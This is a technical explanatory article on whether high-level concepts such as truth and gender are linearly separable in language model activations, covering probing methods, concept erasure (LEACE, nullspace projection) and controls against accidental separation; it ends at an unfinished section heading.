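# Linear separability of high-level concepts in large language models: evidence and limits

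## Activations, concepts and separating hyperplanes

A large language model is a program that predicts text. To predict what comes after a sentence, it turns each piece of the sentence into a long list of numbers and revises that list in dozens of steps. Researchers who study linear separability ask whether, for a concept such as truth, harmfulness or refusal, a flat boundary can put the lists from texts that have the concept on one side and the lists from texts that lack it on the other.

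Flat boundaries appeal to researchers partly because they require little storage and computation. If each list has 4,096 numbers, a boundary takes 4,097 numbers to write down, and checking a new text against it takes one weighted sum. A boundary might also reveal something that a model represents but does not put into words. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open-weight models chains of arithmetic in which they had silently corrupted an earlier step. A flat boundary separated corrupted contexts from clean ones almost perfectly. The models' stated confidence was uninformative because it took only two values, with indistinguishable error rates. However, the same boundary did little better than chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer.

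### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sentence "Paris is in France." might become five tokens: "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and the full stop. For each token the model looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the starting state of the token's *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers this way, and researchers still use this description.

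Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on the current token alone. Both add their results to the running vector, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in symbols, the vector h after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's vector, computes a weighted sum of its entries for each token in the vocabulary, and converts these sums into probabilities for the next token.

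The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists the sizes for eighteen open-weight models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. GPT-OSS 120B has more parameters than either but shorter activations, with 36 layers and 2,880 numbers per activation. In the smaller Llama, the five tokens of "Paris is in France." produce 160 activations, or 655,360 numbers.

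It matters a lot which of the 160 activations one examines. Attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Spain, and it can't encode whether the statement is true. To study a whole statement, researchers therefore usually take the activation at its last token or average the activations over all its tokens. Goel and colleagues tried both.

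Directions in activation space are a more natural place to look for concepts than the individual entries of an activation. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no individual entry is special. Layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so if a weighted sum can pick out a concept, the next layer can pick it out in one step.

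### What it takes to separate two sets

Two sets of activations are *linearly separable* if there is a vector w and a number b such that

w·h + b > 0 for every activation h in one set, and w·h + b < 0 for every h in the other.

Here w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The points where the score is zero form a hyperplane, which is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in 4,096. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and changing b moves the hyperplane towards or away from the origin.

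If each activation has only two numbers, it can be plotted as a dot, and the test is whether a straight line can separate the red dots from the blue dots. For example, the red dots might be at (2, 3) and (3, 4) and the blue dots at (1, 0) and (2, 1). With w = (1, 1) and b = −4, the red dots score 1 and 3 and the blue dots score −3 and −1, so the line separates them.

A rubber band stretched around all the red dots encloses their *convex hull*, and another stretched around the blue dots encloses theirs. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap, which gives an equivalent test that doesn't involve w or b.

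Overlap can arise from a very simple arrangement. Suppose a model records whether a statement contains "not" (horizontal axis, 0 or 1) and whether the claim without the "not" is correct (vertical axis, 0 or 1). The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Spain" are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The false statements "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in France" are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair sits at opposite corners of a square, and the lines joining the pairs cross at the centre. No straight line can separate the true pair from the false pair, because the centre would have to score above zero as the average of two true statements and below zero as the average of two false ones.

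This imaginary model's activations contain enough information to determine whether a statement is true, but no hyperplane separates the activations for true statements from those for false ones. Linear separability is therefore a stricter condition than the presence of the information. A hyperplane can separate the two groups only if some layer has already combined the two facts and written the result to the residual stream.

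### Scores between yes and no

Exact separability is a yes-or-no property of a finite set of points, and in thousands of dimensions a small set can be separable under almost any labelling. Papers seldom report exact separability on its own. Researchers instead fit a *linear probe*, a classifier that scores an activation h by w·h + b, with w and b learned from labelled examples, and test it on held-out examples. Held-out accuracy is the share of those examples that fall on the correct side of the hyperplane.

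The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, three true and three false statements make nine true–false pairs. If the probe scores the true statement higher in eight of those pairs, AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

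AUROC does not depend on b. A probe that scores every true statement between 7 and 9 and every false one between 4 and 6 has an AUROC of 1, but with a cut-off of zero it labels them all true. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on correct and wrong versions of medical facts, written in styles from textbook prose to colloquial speech. On Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, AUROC was 0.73 for textbook prose and 0.75 for patients' wording. A cut-off tuned on one style failed on another, even where the ranking carried over.

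An AUROC of 1 on a test set means that some hyperplane perpendicular to the probe's w separates that set exactly. At 0.98, one in fifty pairs of a positive and a negative example is in the wrong order (or tied), so no choice of b will separate the set exactly, although a different w might.

### Separation, storage and use

Discussions of "linear" concepts often conflate three claims: a hyperplane separates the concept, the model stores the concept as one direction, and the model uses that direction to produce its output. The first claim can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

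Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing concepts linearly from reading them linearly. A model stores concepts linearly if each activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the text expresses that concept. Reading a concept linearly requires a probe vector, which need not point in the same direction as the vector that stores the concept. Suppose a model stores their example concepts, "cat" and "happy", along (1, 0) and (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The probe for "cat" must give zero on the "happy" vector. The vector (1, −1) does this, and applying it to the activation gives 5 − 3 = 2. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1), which gives 3. Both probes recover the correct strengths exactly, although neither points in the direction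 that stores its concept.

The mismatch matters to anyone who changes activations as well as reading them. Adding the cat probe (1, −1) to the activation would raise the reading for "cat" by 2 and lower the reading for "happy" by 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out more generally that probe weights and displacements are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as a list of d numbers. If the first entry of every activation were multiplied by ten, the first entry of the displacement between two activations would also be multiplied by ten, but a probe's first weight would have to be divided by ten to give the same score.

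A concept can also be separable when no single direction stores it. If a model places the seven days of the week around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, but it takes two dimensions to specify which day it is.

Testing whether the model uses a direction requires an *intervention*, which means changing an activation while the model runs to see whether its output changes. A good probe score does not show that the model uses the direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 into components. Only about 12% of the components the probe weighted most were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

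### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Most of this work is based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Researchers did not settle on one meaning as the phrase spread. In his 2023 talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch described giving up on the question of whether the hypothesis was true to work out what it meant.

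Most people now use the distinction that Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind drew in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) between a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form is that all the concepts a network uses are linear directions, and the weak form is that some are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and warned that finding directions for many concepts does little to show that every concept has one.

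A single clear exception would refute the strong form of the claim, that every concept is one direction. Lee and colleagues list several candidates, including the circle of weekdays, which researchers found in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. How strongly the circle counts against linearity depends on what "linear" means. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) acknowledged that the company's earlier definition had mixed up the idea that concepts are one-dimensional with the idea that they add together and scale as vectors do. The note regards adding and scaling as the deeper property, and a circle can have it. The weekdays therefore count against the strong form but are compatible with a looser one that only requires concepts to add and scale.

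The weak form has the opposite problem, because no result can count against it. Suppose a researcher finds that no hyperplane comes close to separating sarcasm in a model's layer 20. A defender can reply that the weak form covers only some concepts, and that sarcasm isn't one of them. Finding a direction for sentiment is also no evidence of a direction for sarcasm, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. The weak form is therefore very probably true, but it gives researchers no basis for predicting whether the next concept they test will be separable.

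### A claim that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose to replace both slogans with a claim about a single case. The researcher first fixes the model, the location inside it (usually a layer), the concept, and the distribution of texts on which to test. Fixing the concept includes choosing a rule for labelling texts, a way of counting errors and a tolerance ε. The model then represents the concept linearly if some weights W and offset b give Wh + b an average error of at most ε over those texts, where h is the activation at the chosen location. For a yes-or-no concept where each wrong label counts as an error of 1, the average error is 1 minus accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires at least 95% accuracy and ε = 0 requires no errors. They define use separately, saying that the model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the output.

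Under this definition, the sarcasm result would count as evidence. If the best linear probe makes more errors than ε allows, the claim about that layer of that model is false, and its defenders cannot save it by switching to a different concept or dataset. But researchers choose ε themselves, so two groups with identical probe scores could still disagree about whether the concept is "linearly represented", although stating ε at least lets readers see why.

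Results depend heavily on the details that the definition requires researchers to state. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a small transformer that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% on the same board in the same model. If the researchers had tested only black and white, they might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

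The choice of texts can matter as much. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested linear probes for gender bias in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. AUROC was 1.000 on counterfactual test sentences but 0.699 on a more realistic mixture.

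## How a separating direction is found

A linear probe can pick up any difference between two sets of texts, so researchers start by writing examples that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for truth in Meta's Llama 2 models. For each city, they wrote one true and one false statement, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was the right answer. Otherwise a probe could have scored well by learning that statements ending in "China" tend to be true. They also made a copy of the dataset with "not" added to every statement. Statements that pair a city with the country people associate it with are true in the original dataset but false in the negated copy, so a probe fitted on both cannot rely on association.

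The next step is to choose a layer and a token. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, mostly used the last token at the last layer, for simplicity. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, fitted a separate probe at every layer of 16 models. Marks and Tegmark first ran an intervention. They gave the model a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". Then they swapped in activations from a run on the true statement about Toronto, one token and one layer at a time. If a swap pushed the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activation carried something the answer depended on. Based on these results, they chose the full stop at the end of the statement, at layer 15, for the 13-billion-parameter model. Activations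 at the last word were less useful because they sometimes clustered by word, grouping true and false "China" statements together.

The researcher runs the model once on each text and saves one activation with the text's label. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%, as well as on whole datasets about other subjects. A researcher who tries many layers should choose the best one using a separate set of cases, kept out of both fitting and testing, because the highest of 40 test scores is partly due to luck.

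### Difference in means and the linear discriminant

The simplest way to get a direction from the saved activations needs no optimisation:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average activation of the cases with the concept, and μ₋ is the average of the cases without it. Setting b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the hyperplane halfway between the two averages.

This difference-in-means direction matches the direction in which a model stores a concept only if the two groups of texts are the same on average in everything else. In the earlier example, a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). Suppose half the texts have "cat" at strength 2, the other half have it at 0, and both halves are equally happy on average. The difference in means is then (2, 0), which points along the stored direction for "cat". If the cat texts are happier by 1 on average, the difference becomes (3, 1), a mixture of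 the two concepts.

As a classifier, the difference in means has another weakness, which is that it ignores how widely the activations spread. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each entry of the activations varies around its group's average and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to noisy directions. The method assumes that each group forms a Gaussian cloud (a multidimensional bell curve) and that both clouds have the same covariance. If so, no classifier can outperform the discriminant with a well-chosen b. If the clouds are Gaussian but have different covariances, the linear score with the highest AUROC uses the inverse of the sum of the two covariance matrices, a result of Su and Liu that *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested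 Data* restates.

The correction needs a lot of data. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer than about 4,096 examples it has no inverse, so researchers have to use an approximation. A covariance measured on one kind of text may also be wrong for another. Marks and Tegmark therefore applied the correction when they tested a probe on the same kind of statements they had fitted it on, and left it out when they tested on other datasets.

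### Two clouds with unequal spread

A two-dimensional example shows how much the correction can matter. Suppose the difference in mean activations between the two groups is (2, 2). Within each group, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 25, and the two are uncorrelated, so Σ = diag(1, 25). The discriminant is then (2/1, 2/25) = (2, 0.08).

For Gaussian scores, AUROC depends only on the gap between the two mean scores and on the spread around them. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives the formula

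AUROC = Φ((m₊ − m₋) / √(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m is a group's mean score, s is its standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With weights (2, 2), the gap is 2×2 + 2×2 = 8 and the variance of the scores is 4×1 + 4×25 = 104. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

| Weights | Gap between mean scores | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
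| Difference in means, (2, 2) | 8 | 10.2 | 0.71 |
| Discriminant, (2, 0.08) | 4.16 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| First entry alone, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Second entry alone, (0, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.61 |

The group means differ by the same amount in both entries, but the second entry has five times the noise. The difference in means weights the two entries equally, so the noise in the second swamps the signal in the first, and the probe does worse than one that uses only the first entry. The discriminant gives the second entry a small weight, so it does slightly better than the first entry alone.

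Rescaling the entries, which statisticians call *whitening*, gives the same answer. Dividing the second entry by 5 gives both entries a variance of 1 and turns the mean difference into (2, 0.4). The clouds are now round, so the difference in means is the best direction. Applying these weights to the original activations requires dividing the second weight by 5 again, which gives (2, 0.08).

The discriminant separates these clouds far better than the difference in means does, but it is a riskier direction to add to an activation. The blog post *diff in means*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, proves that under the usual losses, the weights of every linear probe that beats a constant guess have a positive dot product with the difference in means. Adding the difference in means therefore raises the score of every such probe, and no other direction is guaranteed to do so. In the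 two-cloud example, the weights (−1, 2) give a weak probe, with an AUROC of about 0.56. Adding the difference in means, (2, 2), to an activation raises this probe's score by 2, while adding the discriminant lowers it by 1.84. The guarantee is useful because researchers don't know which weights the model's later layers apply, but it assumes that those layers use the concept linearly, and it covers only the sign of the change.

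### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, a common way to fit linear probes, turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label). It assumes that the log-odds of the concept, log(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. Two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance meet this assumption exactly, and Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data logistic regression then finds the discriminant's direction. On the two clouds above it would also arrive at (2, 0.08). Unlike the discriminant, it needs neither Gaussian clouds nor an estimate of Σ.

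When the training cases are perfectly separable, logistic regression has no finite best w, because doubling the w and b of a separating hyperplane makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. The weights keep growing until the researcher stops the fitting or adds a penalty on large weights. As they grow, the hyperplane moves towards the *maximum-margin* hyperplane, the one farthest from the nearest cases on either side, so a few borderline texts can determine the direction.

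Marks and Tegmark object that this hyperplane tilts to cancel out other concepts that overlap with the one being studied. In the cat example, if happiness varies widely, the maximum-margin weights point along the cat probe (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the stored direction. Logistic regression is therefore a sensible way to classify texts but a poor way to find the stored direction.

### Searching without labels

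All of these methods need labels, and for truth the labels can only be as good as human knowledge. Burns and colleagues tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe followed by the logistic function gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Fitting minimises the average over all questions of

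[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probability of 0.5 for every text would make this term zero, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is near zero. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13.

A probe could also reach a loss near zero by checking whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and did the same for "No". After fitting, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probability that the answer is yes. The loss is the same if true and false are swapped, so the method finds a boundary without determining which side is true. For evaluation, they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. Across five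 pre-2023 models and ten datasets, mean accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with their answers balanced between the two options) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss gives no reason to expect this. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express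 a given property, or fitting may never find a probe that does.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe to pairs of opposite answers without using labels, can find a direction for the wrong feature. The experiments gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. Across 50 fits that differed only in their starting weights, many probes identified the random word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. Simpler methods that look for the main direction of variation in the same pairs behaved similarly, which suggests that the search method's consistency loss contributes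 little.

Contrast-consistent search therefore finds a prominent direction, but not necessarily one that represents truth. Identifying what the direction represents requires labelled cases, which the method was meant to avoid. Researchers still use it, with more controls. Sadiekh and colleagues applied it to pairs of harmful and safe statements, some of which differed only by a "not". They replaced the "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to check whether the probe was responding to negation or just to an extra token.

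### Removing a direction and fitting again

A good probe gives one direction, but others may separate the same groups. Iterative nullspace projection finds them one at a time. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, fitted a linear classifier and removed from every vector its component along the classifier's weights w:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

Once a classifier's direction has been removed from the vectors, that classifier gives every vector the same score. A new classifier is then fitted to what remains, its direction is removed as well, and the process repeats. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension.

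They tested this on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates modern language models, with gender association as the concept. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace".

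The number of rounds does not reliably indicate how many directions a concept occupies. In the example of the two clouds, removing the discriminant (2, 0.08) leaves a direction that still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.61, so the procedure needs a second round. Removing the difference in means (2, 2) leaves only the direction (1, −1), along which the two clouds have the same mean and spread, so AUROC is 0.5 after a single round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for real word vectors. One projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and changed the similarities between other words less.

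### Erasing a concept with LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) showed why the means matter so much by proving that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the groups have the same mean activation. A loss is convex if its graph against the probe's score never curves downwards, as with the loss in logistic regression.

If two groups have the same average activation, no linear probe achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score on the group's average activation, so both groups have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss at that score, so guessing that score every time does at least as well as the probe. If the average activations differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference achieves a lower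 logistic loss than the best constant guess.

To erase a concept from linear probes, it is therefore enough to make the means equal, and many edits do that. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It whitens the activations, projects out the direction that correlates with the concept, and undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no concept, with δ = μ₊ − μ₋, w = Σ⁻¹δ and μ the average of all activations, this comes to

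h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·δ] δ.

LEACE thus uses the discriminant to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the difference in means. With the two clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it moves an activation at (1, −9) to about (0.4, −9.6). A simple projection, which removes the component along the difference in means (2, 2), would move it to (5, −5). If both clouds contain the same number of activations, the average squared change across them is 3.9 for LEACE and 15 for the simple projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix.

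LEACE removes fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection, and the difference grows with the number of categories. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, an early Google language model. The means of 18 categories can differ along at most 17 directions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

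Accuracy and AUROC can stay above chance even after "perfect erasure", because the theorem covers convex losses and the share of wrong answers is not one. Suppose the positive cases score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and the four negative cases all score 0. Both means are zero, yet AUROC is 0.75 and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight cases correctly. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic probe refitted to the erased data would nevertheless have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because its best fit gives every case the same score. They add that this holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, so a probe at chance on those data is no evidence about new cases.

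The means can also be equal overall but differ within subgroups. Ravfogel et al. had warned that a classifier might still recover gender among the nurses in a set of biographies, even if it could not do so across the whole set. He et al. found this problem in image models' representations of chest X-rays. After LEACE had erased the presence of a chest tube, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They also proved that when the concept and the diagnosis are correlated, any edit that equalises the means both overall and within each diagnosis also removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the diagnosis.

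## How to tell a real separation from an accident of dimension

When activations have more entries than there are examples, some hyperplane separates the examples under practically any labelling, so perfect accuracy on the training data doesn't show that the model represents the concept. For example, a linear probe fitted to the activations for 1,200 statements, with 8,192 entries per activation, would classify every statement correctly even if a researcher had labelled them by tossing a coin.

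### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2^N ways to label N points as positive or negative. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate in d dimensions:

C(N, d) = 2 Σ (k = 0 to d−1) of (N−1 choose k).

A linear probe's constant term b acts like the weight on an extra activation entry that always equals 1, so the theorem's d becomes d + 1 for a probe. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which for a probe means that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Their arrangement does not otherwise affect the count.

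The proof adds points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the first N points stays separable under at least one label for the next point. Both labels work exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point. Forcing the hyperplane through a point removes one dimension of freedom, so this happens for C(N, d−1) labellings. Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and the formula follows from this recurrence and C(1, d) = 2.

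A linear probe with a constant term can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points in the plane. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which adjacent corners always have different labels. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") pattern, in which a corner is positive if exactly one of its coordinates is 1. The earlier example of true and false statements with and without "not" has this pattern. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the exceptions are the two labellings that give the inner point one label and the outer three the other.

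For 1,200 statements in 8,192 dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C equals 2^1200 and every labelling is separable. Algebra gives the same result. The probe has 8,193 parameters, and requiring a score of exactly 1 for each positive statement and −1 for each negative one gives only 1,200 equations. If the statements are in general position, these equations have a solution for any set of labels.

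Adding statements makes accidental separation less likely only once there are many of them. For N statements in d dimensions, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. With 8,192 dimensions, that share is 100% up to 8,193 statements and exactly half at 16,386. The large-sample approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes hosted by New York University, gives about 99.9% at 16,000 statements and about one in a million at 17,000. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) overstates the result when it says that a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions can separate virtually any configuration of up to 2,000 points, because only about half the labellings of 2,000 points are separable.

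### When activations vary along only a few directions

Activations often vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have entries, but accidental separation is still possible unless the variation in the remaining directions is exactly zero. For example, no straight line can separate the four corners of a square by label when only opposite corners share a label (the XOR labelling). If one corner is raised by 0.01, the corners no longer lie in one plane, so a plane can separate them. But even the best plane passes within 0.0025 of every corner, so a new case that differs from a corner by 0.01 in height could easily fall on the wrong side.

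Low effective dimension changes the margin and the held-out accuracy, but not whether the training set is separable. A concept that follows the main directions of variation can be separated with a wide margin, and the same hyperplane will probably work on new cases. To fit an arbitrary labelling, the probe has to put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Before fitting a probe, researchers can also use principal component analysis to keep only the directions along which the activations vary most. This method doesn't use the labels, and keeping k directions leaves the probe with k + 1 free parameters instead of d + 1, as *Grounding Probes* (2026) notes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) did this for 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had either refused to answer or answered wrongly. In the original 2,048 dimensions, a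 hyperplane could separate the questions under any labelling, but in the 16 dimensions Kazei kept, it could do so for fewer than one labelling in 10^130.

### Held-out cases and shuffled labels

Testing on held-out cases is the basic protection against accidental separation. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, a hyperplane fitted to the training cases has an expected accuracy of 50% on new ones. Held-out accuracy well above chance therefore rules out a probe that has only memorised individual cases.

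The held-out cases must also differ in substance from the training cases. If a researcher writes ten versions of each story and splits them at random between training and test sets, a probe can recognise the story instead of the concept. Yu, Kong and colleagues guarded against this in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which probed five open-weight models for factors that people weigh when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. They sorted their constructed stories into eight types of scenario and tested each probe on a type absent from its training data. They also fitted and tested probes separately on the Chinese and English versions, so that no probe trained on a translation of a test story.

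Shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe checks the rest of the procedure. If the score stays high, something other than the labels is producing it, such as an uneven class balance or a leak between training and test data. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a probe that sorted activations into three classes had an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models, and shuffling reduced the average to 0.332, almost exactly a third. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated the shuffle ten times across three training runs of small models on formal tasks. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, mean accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 with shuffled labels, while probes trained on the true labels reached at least 0.9997.

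A shuffled-label score should come from the same selection procedure as the real one, so a researcher who reports the best layer should compare it with the best shuffled layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reported that AUROC with shuffled labels averaged 0.488 over all layers but reached 0.622 at the best layer for one combination of model and writing style. With real labels, AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77, so comparing it with the best shuffled layer removes up to about half of the apparent advantage over guessing.

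Shuffling the labels shows little about a probe's capacity to memorise, because even a probe that had memorised every shuffled training label would score at chance on held-out cases. It also can't show whether a successful probe detects the concept or the wording of the texts, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure memorisation, the random labels have to carry over from the training data to the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this by attaching the labels to words. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe could then succeed on new sentences only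 if it recognised the words and had learned their random tags.

They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this as a standard check, but it describes control tasks only as random labels on inputs, which makes them sound like shuffled labels. The table compares linear probes with small neural networks with one hidden layer, both applied to ELMo's first layer.

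| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points better on random ones, so its slight advantage on real tags may come from memorising words. The linear probe also got 71.2% of the random tags right, so its 97.2% on real tags partly reflects how easily it can recognise words.

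The same design would work for whole statements. In a dataset about cities, a researcher could give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city, in both the training and test data. A high score would show that a probe can identify the city from the activation and learn an arbitrary label for it.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. They ran the part-of-speech control, which uses random tags, on GPT-2 Small and on a copy with random weights. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, both models should have given the same score. A linear probe scored 48.8% on GPT-2 Small and 35.8% on the random copy, and a small neural network probe scored 69.6% and 45.7%.

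The objection matters in practice because selectivity can contradict other checks. Li and colleagues also trained a prefix that made GPT-2 output the tag. On the trained model, this method had the lowest selectivity of the three, 19.8 points. Yet on the random copy it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe got 38.8%. The prefix therefore seemed to learn the most on its own according to the control task, but the least according to the random copy.

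Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, because across layers or models a higher value may only mean that words are harder to recognise. Hewitt and Liang suggested this explanation for ELMo's second layer, where the linear probe's accuracy (96.6%) was slightly lower than on the first layer but its selectivity (31.4 points) was higher.

### Comparing with a non-linear probe

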